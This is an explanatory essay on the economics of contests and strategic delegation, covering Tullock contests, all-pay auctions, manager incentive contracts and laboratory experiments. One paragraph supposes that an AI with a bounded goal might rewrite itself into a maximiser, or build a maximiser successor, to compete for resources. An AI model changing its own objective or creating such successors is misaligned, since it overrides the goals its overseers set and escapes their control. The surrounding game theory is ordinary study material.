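# Strategic delegation and self-modification to raise valuation in contests

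## What is a contest, and what does it mean to value the prize more?

In economics, a contest is a competition in which every side spends resources trying to win and doesn't get them back, whatever the result. Two heirs who sue each other over an estate both pay lawyers, and the loser doesn't recover the fees. Companies that lobby for opposite versions of a law both pay for their campaigns. When drug firms race for a patent, the runner-up can't recover what it spent on research, and neither state in an arms race gets back the money it spent on weapons.

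Contestants seldom value the prize equally, and the one who values it more usually spends more and wins more often. A contestant might therefore do better if it valued the prize more. It could hire an agent who cares more about winning than it does. Economists call this strategic delegation, which means letting an agent with different aims act for you because rivals will respond to those aims. A contestant that can rewrite its own objective, as some software might be able to, could change itself instead.

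*An Introduction to Contests* (Beviá and Corchón, 2024) traces the study of contests back to Karl Marx, who saw the struggle over economic surplus as the force that drives history, and then to Mikhail Osipov and Frederik Lanchester, who published the first mathematical model of war between two armies in 1915–1916. In 1967, Gordon Tullock argued that economists had underestimated the harm monopolies do because they ignored what firms spend to obtain one. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, faced 600 lawsuits in securing his telephone patent. In 1980, Tullock introduced the rule that most later work uses to convert contestants' efforts into their chances of winning. The rule applies to many kinds of contest, and *Strategy in contests* (Konrad, 2007) lists marketing, job promotion, elections, sport, litigation and military conflict.

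### The Tullock contest

Take two contestants. The first values the prize at V and the second at W, both in units of effort, so that V = 1 means the prize is worth one unit of effort to the first contestant. They choose their efforts, x1 and x2, at the same time. In the simplest Tullock contest each side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, as in a raffle where every unit of effort buys one ticket. The first contestant's payoff is the value of the prize times the chance of getting it, minus the effort:

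V · x1/(x1 + x2) − x1

The formula also fits a prize that the sides divide, such as disputed land, with x1/(x1 + x2) as the first side's share. Beviá and Corchón treat the two readings as interchangeable in most settings. That works as long as half the prize is worth half as much as the whole, which isn't true for a contestant who would be fully satisfied with a small share.

Suppose the first contestant knows x2. A little more effort raises its chance of winning at the rate x2/(x1 + x2)², so each extra unit brings in V · x2/(x1 + x2)² and costs 1. It should keep adding effort until the gain has fallen to the cost, which happens when (x1 + x2)² = V · x2. Solving for x1 gives the best reply:

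x1 = √(V · x2) − x2

If the rival already spends V or more, the best reply is to spend nothing.

The second contestant reasons the same way and stops where (x1 + x2)² = W · x1. A pair of efforts that satisfies both conditions is a Nash equilibrium: neither side can do better by changing its effort alone. Since both right-hand sides equal the same square, V · x2 = W · x1, and the efforts stand in the same proportion as the valuations. Total effort comes to VW/(V + W), and the first contestant's results are:

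- effort: V²W/(V + W)²
- chance of winning: V/(V + W)
- payoff: V³/(V + W)²

Swapping V and W gives the rival's. Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026) state the general theorem behind these formulas in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*. For any number of contestants, there is exactly one equilibrium in which each picks a definite effort, and at least two contestants always take part. So in a two-person contest, both take part however unequal their valuations.

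If both sides value the prize at 1, each spends 0.25, so together they spend half the prize's value. Each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If instead V = 1 and W = 4, the first contestant spends 0.16 and the rival 0.64, so their chances of winning are 20% and 80%. The first contestant's expected payoff is 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, and the rival's is 3.2 − 0.64 = 2.56. The rival values the prize four times as much and gets 64 times the payoff, because in this contest the ratio of payoffs is the cube of the ratio of valuations.

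### How each side answers the other

A contestant's best reply rises and then falls as the rival's effort increases. It starts at zero, peaks when the rival spends V/4, and returns to zero when the rival spends V. The best reply at the peak is also V/4, so a contestant spends the most when the rival spends the same amount.

To the left of the peak, the contestant's best reply is larger than the rival's effort, so the contestant is the favourite, meaning the side more likely to win. The curve slopes upward there because a weak rival can be beaten with little effort, but when the rival tries harder, extra effort becomes worthwhile. To the right of the peak, the contestant is the underdog and responds to more effort from the rival by reducing its own, because the rival's effort is already so large that a little more of its own would hardly change the odds.

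In the example with V = 1 and W = 4, the underdog would exert the most effort against an effort of 0.25, but the favourite exerts 0.64. If the favourite raised its effort to 0.81, the underdog would cut its own from 0.16 to 0.09, and at 1 the underdog would quit. The favourite would exert the most effort against an effort of 1, so if the underdog raised its effort from 0.16 to 0.25, the favourite would raise its own from 0.64 to 0.75.

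The hump also appears in contests that don't follow Tullock's formula. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, finds it in a large family of two-sided contests in which luck plays a part, provided that luck affects both sides in the same way. If one product developer tries wilder ideas than the other and so gets more variable results, the favourite may no longer raise its effort when its rival does. Results that rely on the hump are therefore most reliable when rivals compete by similar means.

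Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, had already asked what happens when one side can make a commitment, meaning a choice that rivals can see and that the chooser cannot reverse before they respond. A favourite commits to more than its equilibrium effort, and an underdog commits to less. Given the slopes of the best responses, each choice leads the rival to reduce its own effort.

On the same curves, a contestant that values the prize more always puts in more effort. Its rival responds with more effort if that contestant is the underdog and less if it is the favourite. If the underdog's valuation rises from 1 to 2 while the favourite's stays at 4, the underdog's effort rises from 0.16 to about 0.44 and the favourite's from 0.64 to about 0.89. If instead the favourite's valuation rises from 4 to 9 while the underdog's stays at 1, the favourite's effort rises from 0.64 to 0.81,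 the underdog's falls from 0.16 to 0.09, and the underdog's chance of winning falls from 20% to 10%. Kirkegaard shows that the directions of these responses hold across the whole family of contests with evenly applied luck, though their sizes vary.

### When the highest effort always wins

Economists can vary how much luck a contest contains. In the general Tullock contest, each side's tickets equal its effort raised to some power. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024) describes the range. A power of 0 makes the outcome a pure lottery in which effort has no effect, and a power of 1 gives the raffle above. As the power grows without limit, the contest approaches the all-pay auction, in which the side with the highest effort is certain to win and no side gets its effort back.

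An all-pay auction has no equilibrium in fixed bids. If both bids were predictable, the lower bidder would either bid zero or bid just above the other, and the higher bidder would cut its bid to the least that still won. Both sides therefore have to randomize. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, set out the standard solution for two bidders with unequal valuations, which they credit to the economists Hillman and Riley. If W is the larger valuation and V the smaller, the stronger side draws its bid uniformly at random between zero and V. The weaker side bids zero with probability (W − V)/W and otherwise draws its bid the same way.

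Given these odds, neither side can do better by changing its bids. The stronger side's bids are spread evenly from 0 to V, so a bid of x by the weaker side wins with chance x/V. That chance is worth V · x/V = x, exactly what the bid costs, so the weaker side breaks even on any bid up to V and does equally well by staying out. It stays out just often enough that the stronger side expects to gain W − V from every bid in the range. Neither side gains by bidding above V, since a bid of V already wins for certain.

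With valuations of 1 and 4, the weaker side stays out three times in four. The all-pay auction compares with the Tullock contest as follows:

| Valuations 1 and 4 | Tullock contest | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Underdog's effort (average) | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| Favourite's effort (average) | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| Underdog's chance of winning | 20% | 12.5% |
| Underdog's payoff | 0.04 | 0 |
| Favourite's payoff | 2.56 | 3 |

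In this case, removing luck makes the favourite win more often. The favourite also spends less, because the underdog so often doesn't compete.

Real people follow these predictions only roughly. Chowdhury and colleagues report that laboratory subjects tend to spend more than the equilibrium effort in Tullock contests and differ widely from one another. In two-person all-pay auctions, subjects do not necessarily overspend, but their bids bunch at the low and high ends instead of spreading evenly. Stronger opponents discourage weaker ones, as the curves predict. Researchers have attributed the overspending to mistakes, slow learning, impulsiveness and joy of winning, among other things. If joy of winning is part of it, some subjects already compete as if the prize were worth more than the money on offer. The formulas predict the direction of a contestant's response better than the amount spent.

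### True valuation and acting valuation

A contestant's valuation and its cost of effort affect how it fights only through their ratio, as Baye and colleagues show. Suppose winning is worth U to a contestant and each unit of effort costs it c. If it exerts effort x, its payoff is U times its chance of winning, minus c · x. Dividing the payoff by c doesn't change the best choice of effort, so the contestant behaves like one with a valuation of U/c and a cost of 1. A litigant who values a case at $100,000 and pays a lawyer $200 an hour will fight like one who values it at $50,000 and pays $100, because the case is worth 500 hours of a lawyer's time to both. When V is measured in units of effort, it already accounts for the cost of effort.

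*Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a contestant's motivation, meaning its valuation of the prize, V, from its strength, meaning how much its chances respond to effort. A skill that doubles the effect of every hour is equivalent to halving the cost of effort, but a skill that changes the exponent on a contestant's effort cannot be represented by any change in V.

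So far V has been both what the prize is worth to the contestant and the value that determines how hard the contestant fights. These two values can differ once the contestant hires an agent or changes its objective. The true valuation, V for the contestant and W for the rival, is what the prize is worth under the original goal. The acting valuation, a for the contestant and b for the rival, is the value that guides effort in the contest. If the contestant fights for itself and its aims are unchanged, a = V.

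An agent's acting valuation can differ from its true valuation without a mistake or a lie. In an example from Baye and colleagues, producers lobby to run a public utility as a monopoly, against a consumer group that wants prices held to cost. A producer who wins gets the monopoly profits. If the consumers win, they keep that money and also gain from purchases that monopoly prices would have prevented, so their true valuation is higher than a producer's. If the consumers hired a campaign director whose career depended on the result, the director might fight as if even more were at stake, and the group's acting valuation would then exceed its true one.

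The acting valuations determine what happens in the contest, and the true valuation determines how good the result is. The own-terms payoff is the result judged by the true valuation, minus the effort spent. In the Tullock contest it equals

V · a/(a + b) − a²b/(a + b)²

If the underdog from the earlier example, with V = 1 and a rival at 4, fights as if the prize were worth 2, it spends about 0.44 and wins a third of the time. By the acting valuation, its expected winnings are 0.67, which leaves a surplus of 0.22. By its own valuation, it has spent 0.44 for a one-third chance of something worth 1, and is 0.11 worse off than if it had never entered. An underdog that reached the same ratio of valuation to cost by halving its cost of effort would put in the same effort and win equally often, so the rival could not tell the two apart by how they fight. But each unit of effort would cost it half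 as much, and it would come out 0.11 ahead.

The effort term is easy to overlook, and leaving it out can reverse a conclusion. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, study a coordinator who competes through subordinates. The coordinator cannot dictate their bids but can tell each of them how much the prize is worth. The average of these reported values, weighted by the bids, must equal the coordinator's own valuation, so inflating one value requires deflating another. In the best design, the value reported to each subordinate is proportional to the square root of that subordinate's cost.

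In one illustration, the coordinator and a single opponent both value the prize at 1, the opponent's unit cost is 9, and the two subordinates' unit costs are 10 and 3. If the coordinator reports its true valuation to both subordinates, they win about 82% of the prize between them. The paper's formulas put the best reports at about 1.44 and 0.79, which raise that share to about 91%. But the coordinator's objective leaves out what the subordinates spend, and the same formulas imply that their combined costs rise from about 0.28 to about 0.49. After costs, the coordinator's side keeps about 0.54 under honest reports but only about 0.42 under the distorted ones, because the added costs exceed the value of the extra share.

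We need two more terms to discuss artificial agents. A bounded goal, such as keeping one hospital supplied with power, can be fully satisfied by a limited amount of resources or a limited level of success. A maximiser is an agent that always prefers more of what it values.

When an AI with a bounded goal competes with a maximiser for the same resources, the bounded AI may well have less to gain from winning, which would make it the underdog. It could respond by turning itself into a maximiser, or by building a successor that is a maximiser and competes in its place. The general question is when a contestant raises its payoff, measured by its true valuation of the prize, by competing under a higher valuation. The particular question is whether an AI with a bounded goal would gain by making this change when it faces a maximiser.

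## Why would anyone send an agent who wants something different?

Suppose one of the two heirs fighting over the estate would rather give up than pay for a long trial. If her brother knows this, he can hire expensive lawyers and wait for her to drop the suit. He would have no reason to believe her if she said she would fight to the end, because she would still prefer to stop once the bills arrived. But if she irrevocably hands the case to a lawyer who cares only about winning at trial, her brother faces an opponent who will fight to the end, and he may decide that a settlement is cheaper.

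The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a player who can change its own responses can change what its rivals do, because rivals choose their moves by predicting those responses. One way to do this is to appoint an agent with different aims. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, quote Schelling's remark that it may be "rational for a rational player to select irrational agents". In the same sentence, Schelling compares this to a player deliberately destroying its own rationality, so the argument has covered self-modification as well as delegation from the start.

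The brother has to see the appointment and believe that his sister can't reverse it, or he has nothing to respond to. He also has to respond by backing down. If he instead hired a better lawyer of his own, she would have a more expensive lawsuit and no settlement.

### Paying managers to sell too much

In the 1980s, economists turned Schelling's argument into a model of competing firms. Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987) each considered owners who want profit but can pay their managers partly for sales. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, describe the logic with a Cournot duopoly, a market where two firms sell the same product, each decides how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises.

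Call the outputs q1 and q2, and choose units so that each item earns a profit of 1 − q1 − q2. The first firm's total profit is then

(1 − q1 − q2) · q1

For any given q2, this is highest when q1 = (1 − q2)/2. So whenever the rival produces one more unit, a firm that wants profit cuts its own output by half a unit. If both firms follow this rule, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9.

Now suppose the first firm's owner publicly promises the manager a bonus of k for every item sold. The manager then maximises (1 − q1 − q2) · q1 + k · q1. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011) notes that this manager behaves as if each item cost k less to make. The bonus works like a raised acting valuation in a contest because it changes what the firm does without changing what the result is worth to the owner.

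The manager's rule becomes q1 = (1 + k − q2)/2. With a bonus of 1/4, the first firm produces 1/2 and the rival cuts back to 1/4. Each item now earns 1/4 instead of 1/3, but the first firm sells 50% more of them, so its profit rises from 1/9 to 1/8. The rival's profit falls to 1/16. No other bonus would do better, because once the rival has adjusted, an output of q1 earns the first firm q1 · (1 − q1)/2, which is highest at q1 = 1/2.

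The first firm gains only because its rival produces less. If the rival kept producing 1/3, the first firm would earn 1/12 by producing 1/2, less than it earned with an ordinary manager.

The rival's owner can offer a bonus too. If one owner offers a bonus of m, the other's best bonus is (1 − m)/4, so they settle at 1/5 each. Each firm then produces 2/5 and earns 2/25, or 0.08, which is 28% less than if neither paid a bonus. But if only one owner dropped the bonus, that owner would earn even less, about 0.071. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by offering a bonus whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither offered one.

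The order of commitments also matters. Without bonuses, a firm that chooses its output first produces 1/2 and earns 1/8, just as if it had hired the aggressive manager. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let owners announce bonuses before either firm chooses its output. In the two-firm case, only the owner of the firm that produces second pays a bonus, and that firm earns 1/12 while the other earns 1/18. The firm that produces first knows that it faces an aggressive manager, so it produces less.

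### When the rival doesn't retreat

Economists call two sides' choices strategic substitutes when each side does best to choose less as the other chooses more, as with firms' outputs in the Cournot model. Choices are strategic complements when each side does best to choose more as the other chooses more. Prices are usually complements, because when one shop raises its prices, a competing shop can profitably raise its own.

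If firms compete on price, an aggressive manager hurts the owner. The manager cuts the price, the rival cuts its price in response, and both firms earn less. The owner would do better with a manager who is less aggressive than the owner and keeps the price high, because the rival will then charge more too.

Potters and Yang built a model that covers both cases. Each principal, meaning the person the agent acts for, chooses a number λ, and the agent is paid λ times its own principal's payoff plus (1 − λ) times the rival principal's payoff. At λ = 1 the agent wants what its principal wants. Above 1 it also gains when the rival principal loses, and below 1 it gains when the rival principal does well. With the numbers Potters and Yang chose, principals should set λ at 1.4 when choices are substitutes and at 0.6 when they are complements.

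Both principals end up with 67.2 points under either substitutes or complements. Under substitutes, this is less than the 73.5 they would have earned with agents who shared their aims, but under complements it is much more than the 44.4 such agents would have earned them.

### Committing to effort in a contest

In a two-sided contest, efforts are strategic substitutes for the underdog, who responds to more effort from the rival with less, and strategic complements for the favourite, who responds with more. Dixit found that the favourite therefore wants to commit to more effort and the underdog to less.

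In equilibrium, each contestant's effort maximizes its payoff given the rival's effort, so a small change in its own effort barely changes its payoff. The rival's response to that change matters much more, and a contestant always gains when its rival exerts less effort. Each contestant should therefore shift its effort in whichever direction makes the rival cut back.

In the Tullock contest with valuations of 1 and 4, the underdog spends 0.16 and the favourite 0.64. If the underdog spent 0.15 and the favourite didn't react, the underdog's payoff would fall by about 0.0001. But if the favourite sees the cut before choosing its own effort, it spends about 0.625, and the underdog's payoff rises from 0.04 to about 0.044. The favourite gains by committing to spend more. If it commits to 0.65, the underdog cuts its spending to about 0.156, and the favourite's payoff rises from 2.56 to about 2.575.

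Two equally matched contestants have nothing to gain from a small commitment, because each one's best reply is at its peak and barely changes when the other's effort shifts slightly. Dixit's argument covers only small changes, so it leaves open whether a large one would help. Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, proved that no commitment of any size helps in a broad class of two-player symmetric contests. In the simplest case, both sides value the prize at 1 and one commits to an effort of x. Its payoff after the other's best reply is √x − x, which is highest at x = 0.25, the equilibrium effort. With more than two players, commitment does help. Dixit found that any one player will commit to extra effort as long as none of its rivals is an odds-on favourite.

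Dixit also doesn't say how a contestant could commit. Brandauer and Englmaier (2006) point this out in *A Model of Strategic Delegation in Contests between Groups* and propose using a delegate. Commitment is a problem because a contestant who has announced an effort usually wants to change it later. In the example, the underdog's best commitment is an effort of 0.0625, to which the favourite responds with about 0.44. But the underdog would then rather raise its effort to 0.22, and a favourite that expected this wouldn't have lowered its own. In Brandauer and Englmaier's model, each of two countries appoints a politician to handle a dispute, and the politician follows their own preferences once in office. A country that wants to commit to less effort than it would later choose can appoint someone who cares less about the issue. How far each country should go in this depends on the full solution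 of the contest.

Who commits first also matters. Brandauer and Englmaier report a result by Baik and Shogren (1992), who let contestants choose when to set their efforts. The underdog always wants to go first, and the favourite is happy to wait. With valuations of 1 and 4, a favourite that moves first does best by spending 1, which drives the underdog out and leaves the favourite with a payoff of 3. If the favourite waits, the underdog commits to 0.0625 and the favourite gets slightly more, about 3.06. The underdog's payoff is 0.0625, compared with 0.04 when both move at the same time. Both sides gain over moving at the same time because they spend 0.5 in total instead of 0.8.

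When experimenters give the favourite the first move, people behave roughly as Dixit's argument implies. *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) reports that favourites who moved first spent more than the equilibrium effort, and that underdogs often chose the best available response. Contestants also used up significantly more of the prize than they would have in equilibrium without commitment. But the experiment made these commitments binding, so the subjects didn't have to find a way to commit.

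### Delegates in the laboratory

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, tested delegates in an ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a split of some money and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. Some proposers bargained through a delegate and could pay the delegate more for a tougher offer. Proposers who did so ended up with a larger share, whether the experimenters required a delegate or made one optional.

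A proposer's offer is already final, so the proposer doesn't need a delegate in order to commit, and the delegates must have helped for some other reason. *Delegated Trust* (Fershtman, 2007) suggests that responders accept a harsh offer more readily when it comes from a third party, or are reluctant to punish the proposer when this would also punish the delegate. Responders could also gain from having a delegate. But when the proposer could not observe how the responder had delegated, the responder got less, because proposers thought the delegate would accept tougher offers.

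Delegates can also have aims that nobody asked them to pursue. In Fershtman's experiment, students could send money to another player, and the experimenters tripled whatever they sent. Recipients who decided for themselves how much to send back returned 25% of it on average. When a neutral agent decided for them, the agent returned 56%, despite earning a fixed fee and so gaining nothing from being generous with the recipient's money. The groups were small, with 10 and 15 observations.

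Tougher instructions can also backfire. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) describes an earlier experiment by Schotter, Zheng and Snyder, in which the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 6% to roughly 15% when people bargained through agents. The main cause was the price limits that principals set for their agents. Whether the agents earned a fixed fee or a commission made little difference.

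Huck and colleagues ran a more direct test of commitment, using the Cournot model. They recruited 72 students in Berlin and made half owners and half managers. At the start of each of 15 "years", both owners chose between a contract that rewarded only profit and one that added a sales bonus. Everyone saw the contracts before the managers chose outputs. Demand was 60 times larger than in the example above, so the predicted output was 24 for each firm if both owners offered the bonus and 20 if neither did.

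Every owner should have chosen the bonus, but owners chose it only 18% of the time when they faced the same rival throughout. When they met a new rival each year, they chose it 16% of the time if managers set output four times a year and 27% if managers set it once. With new rivals and four decisions a year, no owner offered the bonus in the final five years.

The owners were right to avoid it, because the rival managers didn't retreat as the theory said they should:

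| Average output when only one firm pays a bonus | Firm without the bonus | Firm with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 16 | 28 |
| Same rival throughout | 23.0 | 24.3 |
| New rival each year, four decisions a year | 21.5 | 23.9 |
| New rival each year, one decision a year | 20.6 | 26.3 |

In theory, an owner who alone offered the bonus would earn about 450 points instead of 400. In the markets with fixed rivals, such owners averaged 293, while owners in pairs without bonuses earned about 420 each, judging by their average output. Huck and colleagues think that managers in the weaker position disliked falling behind and gave up some pay to avoid it. Managers with the bonus were also less aggressive than their contracts encouraged them to be.

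Du, Ye and Heywood (2013), in *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, found further evidence that human managers were the obstacle. In a market with one private owner and one public owner, the owners rewarded sales as predicted only when a computer played the manager. A computer maximises whatever its contract rewards, which Huck and colleagues' owners couldn't rely on people to do.

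In later experiments, more owners were willing to use aggressive agents. *Endogenous managerial compensation contracts in experimental quantity-setting duopolies* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzis and colleagues, 2016) let owners reward managers for revenue or for beating the other firm. Potters and Yang report that these owners made their managers more aggressive by paying them less when the competitor's profits were higher.

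Potters and Yang then ran their own model with 180 subjects in Tilburg. Each principal could set λ anywhere from 0 to 2, and kept the same value for three rounds so that the agent could get used to it. Under substitutes, principals chose a competitive value, above 1, in 73.6% of cases. The average λ was 1.38, close to the predicted 1.4. As the theory also predicts, principals earned less than they would have with agents who shared their aims, about 64.5 points on average instead of 73.5.

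Potters and Yang cite some similar evidence from real firms. Bloomfield (2018) found that in industries where firms compete on quantity, executives' pay depends more on revenue when fewer firms share the market. The pattern appeared only after a new rule forced companies to disclose executive pay, as one would expect if owners use pay to influence their rivals.

People sometimes hire agents who are more aggressive than themselves, but it is less clear that they do it for the strategic reason. Under strategic complements, where principals should have chosen gentle agents, they still chose competitive ones in about 60% of cases. Potters and Yang attribute part of this to agents cooperating more than their pay encouraged them to, which gave principals less reason to make them gentle.

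Even under substitutes, principals made their agents more aggressive than was useful. When a principal raised λ, its own agent became more aggressive by about as much as the model predicts, but the rival's agent cut back by less than a third of what the model predicts near equilibrium. Given how agents responded, Potters and Yang calculate that principals should have chosen a λ of about 1.16, well below the 1.38 they chose. Anyone who hires an aggressive agent to make a rival back down should expect the rival to back down less than the model predicts.

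## With two contestants, who gains by acting as if the prize were worth more?

In Brandauer and Englmaier's model, two countries each appoint a minister who handles a dispute according to the minister's own preferences. A country can therefore raise or lower the valuation it acts on by choosing a minister who cares more or less about the prize than its voters do, and the model shows when each choice benefits the country.

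Each country appoints one of its own citizens as minister. Each country then sees how much the other's minister values the prize, and the two ministers choose their efforts at the same time in a simple Tullock contest. Ministers work for free, and all citizens share the cost of the contest equally.

Citizens value the prize differently, so they disagree about whom to send. But each citizen has one best choice, and likes a candidate less the further that candidate's valuation lies above or below it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median voter's favourite then beats any other candidate in a head-to-head vote. Brandauer and Englmaier can therefore treat each country as a single contestant whose true valuation is that of its median citizen. The same mathematics applies to a person who hires an agent or changes their own objective, provided the rival sees the change and believes it will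 last.

### When only one side can choose

Start with a rival whose acting valuation is fixed at b. Write p for the contestant's chance of winning, a/(a + b). The contestant's effort, a²b/(a + b)², is then b · p², so its own-terms payoff is

V · p − b · p²

A delegate who values the prize more always has a higher chance of winning it, so choosing a delegate amounts to choosing that chance, p. Expected winnings grow in proportion to p, but effort grows with the square of p, because the contestant's effort is a share p of the two sides' total effort, which is itself b · p.

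A small increase in p adds to the winnings at the rate V and to the effort at the rate 2b · p. The contestant should stop where the two are equal, at p = V/(2b). Setting a/(a + b) equal to V/(2b) and solving for a gives the best acting valuation:

a* = V · b/(2b − V)

This formula holds when b is more than V/2. When b is V/2 or less, the extra winnings exceed the extra effort all the way up to p = 1, and the contestant should send the most extreme delegate available.

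If the rival's acting valuation equals V, then a* = V and the contestant should act on its true valuation. If the rival's acting valuation is higher than V, the contestant should send a delegate who values the prize less than it does, and if the rival's is lower, one who values the prize more.

The table shows what happens to an underdog with V = 1 that faces a rival fixed at b = 4:

| Underdog's acting valuation | Chance of winning | Own effort | Rival's effort | Own-terms payoff |
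|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/7 (the best choice) | 12.5% | 0.0625 | 0.4375 | 0.0625 |
| 1 (honest) | 20% | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 4/3 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 (matching the rival) | 50% | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 12 | 75% | 2.25 | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| Rising without limit | towards 100% | towards 4 | towards 0 | towards −3 |

The underdog does best with a delegate who values the prize slightly more than half as much as the underdog does. With such a delegate it wins less often, but the rival spends 0.4375 instead of 0.64. If the underdog acts as if the prize were worth a third more than it is, its expected gain falls to zero, and exaggerating further leaves it worse off than staying out.

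A very aggressive delegate can make the rival retreat, since the rival's effort peaks when the acting valuations are equal and falls towards zero as the underdog's acting valuation rises further. But to drive out a rival who values the prize at 4, the delegate has to spend almost 4, and the prize is worth only 1 to the underdog. Even a delegate with an unlimited valuation spends no more than 4, because that is enough to make the rival quit.

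The underdog's best payoff, 0.0625, is the same as it would get by committing to its effort before the favourite moved, because choosing a delegate, like choosing an effort first, selects a point on the favourite's best-reply curve. The delegate also makes the commitment credible. The underdog itself would want to raise its effort once the favourite had cut back, but a delegate who values the prize at 4/7 would not, because an effort of 0.0625 is that delegate's best reply.

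A strong favourite gains by acting as if the prize were worth more. Suppose the favourite's true valuation is V = 4 and the rival's is b = 1. The favourite earns 2.56 by acting on its true valuation, 2.79 by acting as if the prize were worth 9, and about 2.98 by acting as if it were worth 99. More than half of the possible gain comes from raising the acting valuation from 4 to 9. As the acting valuation rises further, the payoff approaches 3, because the favourite's delegate spends close to 1, the weak rival all but gives up, and the favourite almost always wins a prize worth 4.

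A favourite with a smaller lead can exaggerate its valuation too much. If V = 4 and b = 3, the best acting valuation is 6, which raises the payoff only from 1.31 to 1.33. A delegate with an unlimited valuation would spend almost 3 and leave the favourite with about 1, less than it would get by acting on its true valuation. In general, such a delegate leaves its principal with V − b. This is better than acting on the true valuation only if V is more than about 1.62 times b, and better than every finite acting valuation only if V is at least twice b.

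These results require that the delegate's own costs don't rise with its valuation. Brandauer and Englmaier consider a country that funds the contest with a tax that is higher for citizens who value the prize more. A minister who values the prize highly would then pay more tax for each unit of effort, and so would be less inclined to fight. The country could no longer commit to fighting hard by appointing such a minister.

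### When both sides choose at once

The rule for the best delegate is simpler in terms of total effort, which equals b · p. The best p is V/(2b), so total effort at the best choice is V/2. A contestant should therefore raise its acting valuation while total effort is below half the prize's true value to it, and lower it while total effort is above half.

Now suppose both countries appoint their ministers at the same time. If the countries value the prize at 1 and 4 and both ministers act on those true valuations, total effort is 0.8. The underdog would prefer a total of 0.5, and the favourite would prefer 2. If the favourite appoints a more aggressive minister, total effort rises, and the underdog's best response is to appoint a milder one, which brings the total back to 0.5. The favourite then wants an even more aggressive minister.

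The process stops only when the favourite has appointed its most extreme citizen. If that citizen values the prize at c, the underdog does best to act as if the prize were worth V · c/(2c − V), where V is the prize's true value. This amount falls as c rises, but never below V/2.

Here are the results for V = 1 and W = 4, depending on how extreme the favourite's minister can be:

| | Both honest | Limit of 5 | Limit of 10 | Limit rising without end |
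|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite's acting valuation | 4 | 5 | 10 | unlimited |
| Underdog's acting valuation | 1 | 0.56 | 0.53 | towards 0.5 |
| Underdog's chance of winning | 20% | 10% | 5% | towards 0 |
| Total effort | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Underdog's payoff | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.025 | towards 0 |
| Favourite's payoff | 2.56 | 3.15 | 3.325 | towards 3.5 |

The favourite always gains compared with an honest contest. The underdog can gain too, because it saves effort by backing down, but only if the favourite's most extreme minister values the prize at less than 6.25. Above that, the underdog would be better off if neither side could delegate. But since the favourite will delegate, the underdog should still choose a mild minister. Against an opponent who values the prize at 10, the underdog would earn about 0.025 with a mild minister and 0.008 by being honest.

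When both countries can delegate, total effort is always half the smaller true valuation, which is less than two unequal rivals would exert without delegation. The reduction is tiny when their valuations are close and approaches half when they are far apart. Brandauer and Englmaier suggest that a planner who wants to reduce waste might therefore allow delegation, or even require it. The reduction depends on the underdog being able to back down. If only the favourite can delegate and the underdog stays at 1, total effort rises from 0.8 towards 1. Dixit had similarly concluded that a favourite that commits first raises total effort.

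The size of the difference in true valuations barely affects which side becomes aggressive. Suppose one country values the prize at 1 and the other at 1.01, and each has a citizen who values it at 10. Without delegation, each country wins about half the time. When both delegate, the country that values the prize at 1.01 sends its most extreme citizen and wins 95% of the time, while the other sends a citizen who values it at 0.53.

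Such an extreme result from such a small difference depends on the model's assumption that both sides know exactly who values the prize more. If both countries thought they were the favourite and sent someone who valued the prize at 10, each would spend 2.5 for a 50% chance of winning something worth about 1.

A difference in wealth can also reverse the roles. Brandauer and Englmaier point out that a tight budget works like a lower cap on how extreme a minister can be, since a minister can't spend what the country doesn't have. If the country that cares more is poor enough, the richer country can exploit its rival's inability to fight hard.

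### Equal rivals and unlimited valuations

If both contestants value the prize at 1, both want total effort to be 0.5. Many pairs of delegates produce that total, and each pair is an equilibrium. If both delegates act on the true value, each side's payoff is 0.25. If one acts as if the prize were worth 2 and the other as if it were worth 2/3, the payoffs are 0.375 and 0.125. With values of 10 and 0.53, they are 0.475 and 0.025. The payoffs add up to 0.5 in every equilibrium, so whatever one side gains by being more aggressive, the other loses.

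Brandauer and Englmaier see no reason to expect one of these equilibria rather than another. Each country would like to be the aggressive one, but a country that expects its rival to act on its true valuation gains nothing by changing its own. Possajennikov (2010), in *On Delegation in Contests and the Survival of Payoff Maximizing Behavior*, likewise finds that in two-player contests the best contract makes the agent want what the principal wants. He traces related results in symmetric games to the best-reply curve, which has to be flat at the equilibrium, as it is for equally matched rivals in a Tullock contest.

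Brandauer and Englmaier also suggest that two firms competing in two markets could each hire a chief executive who favours a different one. Each firm would then hold its own market almost unchallenged, and they would avoid an intense fight in both. By their own formulas, however, equal firms would save nothing. Suppose each market is worth 1 to both firms, and each executive values the favoured market at 10 and the other at 0.53. Each firm then earns about 0.475 in its favoured market and 0.025 in the other, for a total of 0.5, which is what it would earn if both executives valued each market at 1. The saving disappears because an executive who cared that much about a market would spend nearly half its value to the firm defending it.

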